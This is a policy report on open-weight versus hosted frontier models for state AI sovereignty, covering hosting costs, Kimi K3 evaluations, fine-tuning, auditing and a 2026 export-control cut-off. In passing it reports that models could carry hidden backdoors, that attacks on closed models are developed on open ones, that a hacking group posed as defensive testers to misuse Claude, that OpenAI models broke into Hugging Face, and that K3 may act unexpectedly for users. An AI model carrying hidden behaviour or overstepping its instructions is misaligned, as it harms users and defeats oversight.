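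CNAS advises Washington to make access to American AI more predictable because it thinks no country, not even the closest allies, will accept complete reliance on American technology. The buyer can also improve its position before signing by owning the chips, keeping spares, and insisting that the site be able to run other models. Brookings recommends stockpiling chips and keeping open-weight models ready in case a closed one is withdrawn. A country with a suitable data centre could then load a weaker model the same week, without needing a key from anyone.

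## The case for running downloadable models at home

A government that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines does not need a host. It can keep using the model whatever the developer or the developer's government decides, and it can fine-tune the model without asking anyone. It also doesn't have to protect the weights from spies, because anyone can already download them. But the best hosted models are better. The wider that gap, the worse a downloaded model is as a substitute, and the more a host can demand of states that want something stronger.

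### Inference sovereignty

Woodward and Rogoyski think even states with little AI capability can afford what they call "inference sovereignty", which means controlling the machines that run open-weight or licensed models for their government offices and critical infrastructure. They list it alongside three cheaper investments and give all the costs as order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Investment | What the state gets | Indicative cost |
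|---|---|---|
| Inference sovereignty | A service that survives the withdrawal of a foreign model | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| National models | Open-weight models fine-tuned for local languages and priority fields | Less than $10 million per model |
| Evaluation and talent | People who can test, adapt and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Data and governance | Control over national data and the legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and institutional |

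Even at $300 million, the first item would cost less than a thousandth of what Leicht budgets for a joint frontier programme. Woodward and Rogoyski note that most of the economic value and nearly all of the legal exposure come from running models, although most of the money governments announce is for training them.

They advise governments to store the weights locally and own enough chips to serve them, because a download site or a hosting company can close as easily as an API. Organisations would use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and regularly practise switching critical work to the locally run model. A withdrawal like the one in June 2026 would then leave them with a worse service instead of none. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly directs national-security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from several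 suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

Running such a service takes engineering work as well as a downloaded model and chips. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the further training of frontier models for sovereign AI, describes a platform that serves models from 11 clusters in four regions. Separate machines check each user's permissions and send each question to a cluster, so engineers can replace one part without stopping the other. The platform runs on two cloud providers, which protects it if one fails but leaves it dependent on outside companies. A state that wants full control would have to do the same work on its own hardware.

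The original file of an open-weight model needs no protection from theft. But if a tax authority fine-tunes the model on its case files, the new version may reveal some of them, so the authority has to guard it. The authority also has to check that nobody altered the weights on the way from the developer to its servers. Most governments already protect sensitive files and verify software, and these tasks are much easier than defending a frontier model against an operation that one of the most capable states treats as a priority.

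### What it takes to serve Kimi K3

The largest open models need a lot of hardware. One example is Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which was the strongest open-weight model when it came out. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026 and, according to the AI research firm SemiAnalysis, released the weights on 27 July.

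1. Moonshot stores the weights in a four-bit format. At half a byte each, 2.8 trillion weights take 1.4 terabytes. The format adds some scaling factors, and parts of the model probably use more bits. A posted copy of Kimi K3 has 96 files of about 17 gigabytes, or about 1.6 terabytes in all.
2. The whole file has to fit into the chips' own memory. Moonshot AI's model card, as Dell's catalogue of models reproduces it, lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as compatible. Eight such chips, with up to 288 gigabytes each, hold about 2.3 terabytes. That is enough for the weights, with some 0.7 terabytes left for the conversations in progress. Older H100 chips have 80 gigabytes each, so the weights alone would fill 20 of them.
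3. One server is enough to load the model but not to serve it efficiently to many users. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips with very fast links between them.

The links between chips matter because different parts of the model process different tokens. K3 has 896 "experts", parts of the network that specialise during training, and it sends each token to only 16 of them. Each token therefore uses about 104 billion parameters, less than 4 percent of the total. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts. If an operator spreads the experts over 64 chips, each chip holds 14 of them, and the chips constantly exchange data. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated K3 in 192 configurations of servers and networks. On average, communication took 89 percent of the total time, and the slowest configuration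 took almost 16 times as long as the fastest. These simulations suggest that a ministry could buy enough chips and still get poor service by connecting them badly.

Woodward and Rogoyski's prices for large clusters imply $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, and their power figures imply 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip. A group of 64 chips would cost about $2 million to $3 million and draw roughly 100 kilowatts. Two sites with ten groups each would cost $38 million to $64 million. A small buyer would pay more per chip and would also need staff, spare parts and a building, but the total would still be within Woodward and Rogoyski's range for inference sovereignty. Abu Dhabi's government cloud already has enough chips for about 60 such groups. The number of officials each group could serve depends on how heavily they use it at the same time, and an AI agent that works for hours uses far more computing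 than a request for a summary.

### How far behind the open models are

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* rated open-weight models uncompetitive with the frontier, but measurements from 2026 are somewhat more positive. On 29 May, Epoch AI reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many benchmarks, the average gap was 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The previous figures were three months and 7 points, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

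On cyber tasks, however, open models are catching up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that they lag closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, from beginner exercises to problems that need a decade's experience. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In longer simulated attacks on computer networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

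Other estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, found that DeepSeek V4 trails the American frontier by eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote after K3's launch that the gap between Chinese and American models was now close to "a matter of weeks" (according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks K3 is at least four months behind and probably six. Moonshot says K3 trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with a "noticeable gap in user experience".

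Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that the private tests may exaggerate the gap, because the testers often use outside hosting companies that may run the models badly. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, criticizes Epoch and CAISI for using simple test programs instead of the coding tools that developers train their models to use. Four to eight months seems a reasonable range for the lag in mid-2026, and Fedasiuk's estimate looks too optimistic except on a few selected tests.

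A lag in months can also hide how much more capable closed models are. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, a widely used measure of general ability. A closed model had reached that score only 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 already had 60. AISI notes that its four-to-seven-month estimate for cyber tasks compares open models with closed ones from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps it had seen. It does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

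Most office work does not need securely hosted frontier models. The think tank ORF Middle East argues that Chinese open models are already sufficient for most business uses, and that buyers choose on price once a model is good enough. It reports that Chinese models' share of weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, rose from under 2 percent in October 2024 to over 45 percent in April 2026. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge K3 and GLM 5.3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that have made Anthropic a lot of money.

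The savings from downloadable models are less consistent than their popularity suggests. AISI calculated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce cites similar average costs per task for K3 ($0.95) and GPT-5.6 Sol ($1.06). These prices are for hosted services, and a ministry that runs a model on its own chips might well pay more per answer if the chips sit idle every night. Control is a better reason than price to run the largest models at home.

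### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI jointly tested K3's cyber abilities and published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. In the first part of the assessment, which CAISI (2026) calls preliminary, they used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and measures how far the model gets in turning each one into a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent, and GLM-5.2, the previous best open model, scored 24 percent.

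In the second part, each model had to break through a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model started with initial access to the network and could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
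| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | Not reported | 6 and 7 for the two strongest |

K3's failure to produce full exploits matters most for a state that wants to find serious flaws before its enemies do. An open model that finds half of a browser attack may help a skilled analyst, but it is a poor substitute for one that can complete the attack alone. But K3's single complete run shows that an open model can now break into a small, badly defended network without human help, which only closed models had done in the institutes' earlier tests.

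The comparison has several weaknesses. The testers turned off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help from them than these scores suggest. Moonshot's hosting of K3 let the testers run only some of their usual tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on the 41 browser tasks. The simulated network has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate route to the end. These simplifications make the absolute scores hard to apply to real networks, but the gap between K3 and the leaders is more reliable because they affect all the models.

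### How open weights limit a host's terms

A state that can run K3 at home would pay a host only for the difference between K3 and the hosted model. The host's conditions have a cost too. They may include fees, security rules, limits on use, inspection of the state's questions or a promise to avoid Chinese technology. The state gains from accepting them only if

(1 − p) × V − p × L > C.

Here V is the yearly value of the hosted model's lead over the open one, p is the chance of losing access that year, L is the cost of the disruption if that happens, and C is the yearly cost of the conditions. The simplifying assumptions are that a cut-off lasts the whole year, that the state then falls back on its open model, and that both models cost the same to run.

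Suppose, for illustration, that the hosted model is worth $1 billion a year to a country compared with having no model, and that a sudden cut-off would cause $100 million of disruption.

| Situation | Value of the lead (V) | Risk of cut-off (p) | Most the state would accept in conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open model exists | $1,000 million | 10% | $890 million |
| An open model provides 60% of the value | $400 million | 10% | $350 million |
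| An open model provides 80% of the value | $200 million | 10% | $170 million |
| An open model provides 60%, but the host is unreliable | $400 million | 50% | $150 million |

In the second row, the state expects to gain 90 percent of $400 million, or $360 million, and to lose 10 percent of $100 million, for a net gain of $350 million. A decent open model therefore reduces what the host can demand by more than half, even if the state never uses it. In the last row, an unreliable host can lose as much bargaining power as it would if open models improved a great deal. If the host reduced the risk of a cut-off from 50 to 10 percent, it could ask for conditions worth $200 million more a year.

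Whether a state office prefers a hosted model to one run at home will depend on its work. A tax office that can do its job with K3 has almost nothing to gain from a hosted model, so it will reject intrusive logging or long approval procedures. A cyber-defence agency may gain a lot and accept strict rules. If a host imposes those same rules on everyone, it will probably lose the tax office as a user and no longer be able to watch for misuse there.

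The lag also limits how long a host can make its allies wait. If open models are four months behind, a state that gets a hosted model five months after its release may receive a model no better than one it could download. Australia's two-month wait for Mythos Preview was within that limit. The staged releases that Leicht expects may exceed it, though hosted models would keep their advantage in abilities that open models have not yet matched, such as full browser exploits.

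Hosts have some influence over how far open models lag behind closed ones. Mowshowitz considers K3 "somewhat distilled" from other models. If closed developers made distillation harder, open models might fall further behind, and hosted access would become more valuable. But the stricter checks Leicht expects against distillation would add to the cost of hosted access, offsetting part of the host's gain.

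### Whether the releases will continue

No one can switch off a downloaded model, but its developer can stop publishing new ones. If the best open model is four months behind the frontier today and releases end, it will be 16 months behind in a year, and hosts will be able to demand more. Developers already withhold the weights of some of their strong models. Epoch's data list Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through an API, although both companies have published the weights of other models. ORF Middle East reports that Alibaba arranged for an American company, Fireworks AI, to host Qwen 3.6 Plus on Western infrastructure. Users of that service still depend on a host, and a Chinese developer owns the model.

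Governments may also restrict future models. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing might do so if, for example, someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. China has shown that it will use its powers over AI companies abroad. In April 2026 it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from Beijing to Singapore.

The other risk is US policy. In July 2026, reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models led to two public appeals. On 22 July the Little Tech Association wrote to the White House science office and the Commerce Secretary on behalf of 179 founders and companies, including the start-up investor Y Combinator. It wanted safeguards to depend on a model's abilities, users and deployment, not on whether its weights are public. It accepted stricter rules for government systems that use a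 model a foreign adversary controls or operates remotely. It did not think these rules should cover American companies that run published weights on their own machines, unless the adversary kept some control or could see the data.

Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Mistral and others argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that a few closed models would be single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. Both groups have a commercial interest. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and nearly half of the founders Y Combinator surveyed relied on such models for most of their live services. The leading closed developers have the opposite interest and did not sign the second statement when it appeared. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI and Anthropic were making their own case to officials that week. A critic quoted in Axios's *China's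 open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) said that American developers' lobbying against open models showed they were "clearly worried" about the competition.

In August, Woodward and Rogoyski still treated a restriction as a possibility. An American ban would leave the weights on a server in Lisbon, but it could stop American cloud companies from hosting the model. ORF Middle East also expects Washington to treat heavy users of Chinese models much as it treated buyers of Huawei's telecoms equipment. A country that runs K3 on Nvidia chips would have reason to worry about its next chip order. Woodward and Rogoyski note that American controls on encryption software had collapsed by 2000 because anyone could copy the software. They add that controls that eventually fail can still do years of damage, so they recommend keeping lawfully obtained copies at home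 before any rule changes.

### Doubts about where the models come from

Most states that want the strongest open model have to take a Chinese one. In July, the market-research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) found no Western open model as capable as the Chinese models K3 or GLM-5.2. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a group of British companies is building an open national model on the Isambard-AI supercomputer for release in late 2026, but the machine draws about 5 megawatts, a small fraction of what a frontier cluster uses.

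Running a Chinese model on an isolated network stops it from sending data to China, but does not remove biases or hidden behaviour that the developer trained into the weights. ORF Middle East points out that developers of open-weight models usually keep their training data and methods secret, so a buyer stops depending on a supplier's service but starts depending on a file it cannot fully inspect. A model could, for example, write slightly less secure code for certain users, and ordinary tests might miss it. No one has shown that K3 does this, and American closed models are even harder for foreigners to examine. But a state should probably spend the tens of millions a year that Woodward and Rogoyski suggest for evaluation before it lets any such model manage a power grid. Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear, and advises operators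 to set explicit limits.

### The same models for attackers

Criminals and hostile states can download K3 too. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests. As with stolen weights, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model. Özcan and colleagues propose letting developers publish a model's weights only after tests show that the risks are manageable, and offering more restricted access to models that fail. Under such a rule, states that rely on open weights would probably lose access to the most capable models first.

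Restrictions alone would not help defenders much, because attackers would ignore them. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a country could lose access to frontier models for its own defence while still facing attackers who have models nearly as capable. Open models can help in that situation. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used open-weight models to fight them off. Much routine defence, such as sorting through logs and deciding which flaws to fix first, does not need a frontier model.

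The main disadvantage for defenders is that a state using only open models gets each new ability on the same day as its attackers. AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare, by finding and fixing flaws before everyone has similar tools. So even a government that runs K3 for its ministries has reason to pay for early hosted access for its cyber-defence agency.

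## What users lose when they do not hold the weights

A cyber-defence agency that pays for early access to a hosted model can do less with it than if it held the weights. Some of the missing abilities are hard to do without, while others matter little to most users. The host could grant many of them without letting the weights leave its building, so the loss depends partly on what the host is willing to offer.

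The table compares three levels of control over the same model, so it does not cover any gap in ability between hosted and open models. "Deeper structured access" means that the user can change or examine the model on the host's machines.

| Function | Plain API | Deeper structured access | Own copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting internals | No | Yes, if the host runs the user's analysis or admits its staff | Yes |
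| Independent testing | Of behaviour only | Most tests, for as long as the host allows | All tests of the model, but not of its training data |
| Fine-tuning | No | Yes, by the methods the host supports | Yes, by any method |
| Setting refusals | The user can add rules but not lift the host's | Partly: the host can relax its rules for approved users | Yes |
| Freezing a version | Until the host retires it | For as long as the contract lasts | Indefinitely |
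| Working offline | No | Only on a sealed machine that the host supplies | Yes |
| Keeping queries private | The user relies on the host's promises | Partly: special hardware can limit what the host sees | Yes |
| Building products | Yes, on the host's terms | Yes, with more adaptation | Yes, within any licence |
| Training local experts | In using models | Also in testing and adapting them | Also in running and rebuilding them |

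Keeping a version indefinitely is the only function that strictly requires the user to have its own copy. A willing host could provide most of the others, at least in part. But some hosts now offer less than they used to, most clearly in fine-tuning.

### How hosted fine-tuning works

An example in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* shows how few decisions the user makes.

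1. The user collects examples of questions with the answers the model should give, and uploads the file to the host's storage.
2. The user picks a base model and may adjust three settings: how many times the training goes through the examples, how large its corrections are, and how big the "adapter" is.
3. The host's machines do the training, while the user's program checks every minute whether they have finished.
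4. The user receives a name and an address for the tuned model, and sends questions there.

An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that the host trains while leaving the original weights unchanged. In a common method, low-rank adaptation, the host replaces a layer's weights W with W + BA. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers. B could have 8,000 rows and 4 columns, and A could have 4 rows and 8,000 columns. Together they would contain 64,000 numbers, a thousandth as many as W. The host can therefore store adapters for many customers and use them all with one copy of the model. But an adapter only works with the weights it was trained on, so the customer loses its investment when the host retires the base model.

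A user who tunes a hosted model cannot see what the training changed inside it, and can only look for side effects by asking it more questions. The user also cannot choose the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training. A medical developer might want a missed emergency to count ten times as much as an unnecessary referral, but with ordinary hosted tuning it can only add more examples of emergencies and hope for a similar effect. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts custom loss functions in the same category as full access to the model's internals, and classes tuning on one's own data as a shallower form of access.

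Even this limited service may not last. In May 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before. Existing customers cannot start new tuning jobs after 6 January 2027, and their tuned models will stop working when OpenAI retires the base models. Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* said in August 2025 that the Gemini API no longer had a tunable model, and directed customers to its cloud platform, Vertex AI. Vertex AI did not solve the problem for one developer, whose Google forum post, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, describes a commercial service built on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro. That model was due to shut down in June 2026, and Google had not yet made any Gemini 3 model tunable.

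Microsoft has been more accommodating with some of the same OpenAI models. Its Foundry blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) offered current customers more time to train new versions of those two models. Microsoft also keeps fine-tuned models running for a time after the base model's general retirement. A user state could ask for the same terms in its contract, since the obstacle is the cost of keeping an old model running, not the security of the weights.

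### What testers can establish from outside

A state may want its own experts to check a model before hospitals or ministries rely on it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers with only black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs and read outputs, will miss important faults. They can prove that a fault exists by triggering it, but they cannot rule one out, because they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

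If a tester sends 1,000 randomly chosen questions and gets no dangerous answers, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A service that handles a million such questions a day could still give nearly 3,000 dangerous answers daily. The calculation also assumes that real questions resemble the sample, so it gives no assurance against a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when someone enters a particular phrase.

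Access to the internals provides other kinds of evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of a tester who wants to know whether a model flatters its users' political views. Through an API, the tester can only compare the model's answers to self-described liberals and conservatives. With white-box access, which includes the weights and the numbers the model computes along the way, the tester can check whether those numbers contain any information about the user's politics. If they do not, the model probably cannot adjust its answers to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues admit that these methods are imperfect and still in development.

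The weights also make it easier to search for attacks, because a tester can use them to calculate which changes to a question would push the model towards a forbidden answer. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. A state with only an API can likewise use a downloaded model to develop attacks for testing a hosted one.

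*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit and defends its value. Black-box tests show how the whole system, including its filters, behaves in practice, which is what a hospital most needs to know. But if the system refuses a dangerous request, someone testing through an API cannot tell whether the model or a separate filter refused it, and the host could change the filter the next day.

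Testers can examine a model more deeply without holding its weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the host runs the tester's analysis on the real model and returns only the results. Testers could first develop the analysis on a mock model, or work in a secure room at the developer's site. The host still has to check what it sends back, because some intermediate results would let a tester reconstruct the weights.

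Few testers have had access like this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders often get only an API and depend on the developer's discretion, although AISI, CAISI and the non-profits METR and Apollo Research have sometimes had deeper access. A small state without a well-known testing institute will probably be offered less. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 RUSI commentary, adds that there is no shared understanding of what "adequate" access for testers means, and that some security researchers are unsure what kind of access they have been given.

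Testers also need time. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With less than three weeks, testers usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. An owner of the weights can take as long as it likes, but would still need the developer's records to check the training data.

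### What happens when the host retires a version

Hosts regularly withdraw old models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but previews may get only two weeks. OpenAI can shorten these periods for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and says requests to a retired model will fail.

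OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and will remove it from the API on 11 December 2026, sixteen months later. It gave six months' notice of that removal, but in October it gave only three months' notice that it would shut down versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI's list of retirements includes no safety or compliance reason for the shorter notice.

Replacing a model is most disruptive for a validated system, one whose maker has shown that it performs well enough on a fixed set of tests, because the results apply only to the version tested. Suppose doctors check a medical assistant on 2,000 conversations. The old model makes 40 mistakes and its successor makes 30. If 20 of those 30 are in conversations that the old model handled correctly, the new model is better on average but worse for some patients. The maker has to find out why, adjust its instructions to the model, and run all 2,000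 conversations again in case the change caused new mistakes. At five minutes per conversation, one full review takes about 167 hours of doctors' time.

If the whole process takes four months, three months' notice leaves the product without a validated model for a month. Even if the maker starts on the day a model is released, it gets only a year of use if the host retires the model after sixteen months. The recommended successor can also change during the process. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI advised GPT-5 customers to move to GPT-5.6 Sol, but by November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol.

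Customers can sometimes get more time with a model that is being retired. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity that keeps a model available after its shutdown date. It also brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT after some subscribers complained that they needed longer to switch, though OpenAI (2026) later set its final removal for February 2026. An organization that holds the weights doesn't have to ask the developer for an extension. OpenAI will also remove o3 from its API in December, but Los Alamos can keep running the copy on its own supercomputer.

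A host could also change a model without announcing it. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, warns that a provider could slow the service, reduce its accuracy or replace the weights overnight. She gives no example of a provider doing this to a state. A user would have trouble proving such a change, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. The user can rerun a fixed set of tests every week and look for a drop in the average score, while an owner can compute a checksum of the file, a short code that changes if any of the weights do.

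### Two users with different needs

The ratings below are judgements about how much each of two example users would lose with a plain API. One is a national cyber-defence team that protects ministries and power stations. The other is a five-person company that builds a medical assistant for speakers of a minority language.

| Function | Cyber-defence team | Medical company |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting internals | Medium: could help it look for backdoors | Low: it has no staff for this |
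| Independent testing | High | High, but mainly of the answers |
| Fine-tuning | Medium | High: the model is weak in the language |
| Setting refusals | High: its work resembles an attack | Medium: filters may block questions about drugs or sex |
| Freezing a version | Low: it wants the newest model | High: it must repeat its validation |
| Working offline | High during an attack | Medium: some clinics have poor connections |
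| Keeping queries private | High: they reveal unrepaired flaws | High: they contain patients' details |
| Building products | Low | Medium: it can build on an API but cannot control the terms |
| Training local experts | High | Low |

### The cyber-defence team

The team has good reason to want the strongest model available. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that a ransomware campaign led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency in 2022. They also cite Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that found a critical flaw in the widely used SQLite database software in July 2025. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and the developers fixed it before anyone exploited it.

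For a cyber defender, the worst problem with a plain API is the host's refusals. A defender may ask the model to write a working attack to find out how serious a flaw is, and the host cannot easily tell that request from a criminal's. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group told Anthropic's Claude that it was doing defensive security testing, then used it for most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. Such cases give hosts reason to become stricter, and honest defenders will then get more refusals.

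Special programmes for approved defenders solve much of this problem without handing over the weights, but they leave users uncertain about which models they will have access to. OpenAI will retire the preview version of its GPT-5.5 cyber model on 1 February 2027. It recommends replacing it with "The most capable cyber model available to you", so a foreign team cannot tell from the notice which model it will be able to use next.

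The team is also less able to investigate its own mistakes. Suppose an AI agent shuts down a healthy server during an attack. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), an organisation that uses someone else's model can normally examine the logs, its instructions to the model, the documents the model looked up and a record of the tools it used. The team could use these to work out what the agent did, but it would need the host's help to examine the weights or training data for the cause.

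The loss of offline access is easier to make up for. If the team must disconnect its network to stop an intruder, it loses the hosted model just when the team is busiest, but a less capable open model on its own machines can still sort through logs. Such a team would do well to combine access to a hosted model that refuses fewer requests with a small local system for emergencies.

### The medical company

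The company's needs are almost the opposite. Suppose its assistant asks patients about their symptoms and tells them how soon to see a doctor. The model understands the language fairly well but confuses some words for pain. The company has several thousand conversations that nurses have corrected, and fine-tuning would be a natural way to use them.

A new company can no longer tune a model this way on OpenAI's self-serve platform. It could try another host, or it could skip tuning and send the model a glossary and a few similar conversations with each question. That makes every question longer and more expensive. When the host retires the model, the company can reuse the material with the replacement, but it would still have to validate the new model.

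For a company building a medical product, being able to tune an open-weight model and keep the result matters more than access to the newest model, provided the open model is good enough. The company can test this by running both models on the same 2,000 conversations. If the hosted model makes 30 mistakes and the tuned open model makes 36, the company could reasonably choose the open model, as long as none of its mistakes are more dangerous. If the open model makes 120, control over the version does not justify the harm to patients.

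The company would gain little from access to the model's internals, because it has nobody to study them. A national testing institute could examine the model once on behalf of all the country's small developers, if the host or the open-weight developer gave it enough access.

### What poorer countries stand to lose

The language problem may be worst for small companies in poorer countries, because frontier developers have little commercial reason to serve languages whose speakers can pay little. RUSI lists several projects that are trying to fill the gap: Latam-GPT, which Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, announced in February 2026; SEA-LION in Southeast Asia; UlizaLlama in Africa; and Sarvam in South Asia. RUSI expects American restrictions to push more countries to use open weights, build national language models, develop local skills and protect their own databases.

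That list gives some idea of what governments think hosted models fail to provide, but it is RUSI's interpretation from London, not the countries' own account of what they lose. India's example suggests that countries do not always aim to control the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how India uses Sarvam's models, trained on Indian languages, in health and education, and judges them by their usefulness rather than by whether they match the best American models.

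Gupta is more concerned about hidden choices in imported models. She compares these models to the Rafale fighter jets India bought from France. France kept the source code for the radar, the mission computer and the electronic warfare system, so India needs French permission for major changes, including fitting its own weapons. A state that buys a foreign model may not know what the developer trained it to prioritise or refuse. A state using a plain API is in an even weaker position, because it depends on the provider every time it uses the model, while India can fly its jets without asking France.

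The effect on skills is harder to measure. People can learn to build useful services through an API, and for many students this is the more marketable skill. But students cannot learn how to serve a large model, change its weights or study its internals if they only see its answers. Özcan and colleagues cite a GitHub report that counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the platform in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. GitHub linked this growth only indirectly to the availability of open tools, so the report is weak evidence that open weights build expertise, but it shows that many people in these regions want to do more than buy a finished service.

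### What owners of the weights give up

Owners have to do work that a host would otherwise do. To move to a better model, a hosted user changes the model name in its software and repeats its tests, while an owner has to obtain the new weights, fit them onto its chips and make the model run efficiently. An owner that keeps the old version for stability also keeps its faults, including any ways round the safeguards that attackers discover later.

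A host can fix such a weakness for all its users at once. With open weights, each owner has to notice the problem and fix its own copy, and some never will. The host can also look for misuse across many accounts. Anthropic discovered the spying campaign that used Claude because the group was working through Anthropic's service. It could not have monitored a copy running on the group's own machines. An owner has to monitor for misuse itself, which is reasonable for a national agency but difficult for a company of five.

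Spare capacity is expensive too. Suppose the cyber-defence team needs 20 extra groups of 64 chips during a major attack that lasts one week a year. Woodward and Rogoyski's prices imply $2 million to $3 million per group, so the team would spend $40 million to $60 million on chips it used 2 percent of the time. Sharing a host's chips avoids most of this cost if attacks hit different countries at different times. But if one attack hits many countries at once, they will all need the host's chips in the same week, so the team should pay for a reserved share.

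The host's security staff may be the hardest part to replace. The medical company, for example, has to protect its patients' conversations and the model it trained on them. It could run its own copy of the model on machines rented from a cloud provider, which would guard the building and maintain the hardware. The company could then tune the model and keep the version it had validated, but it would still have to trust the provider with its patients' data.

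## Whether a host's promise of access can be made to hold

A state that runs public services on a hosted model needs the host to keep serving it even during a dispute. A friendly host can cut off access within hours, as the United States did in June 2026. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and customers worldwide lost access to both that evening. The interruption lasted only 18 days, but it is the best available test of the guarantees a user state might ask for.

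### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model, including to any foreign person anywhere. That covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

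The letter did not bar American users. Anthropic cut them off anyway because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed online for everyone.

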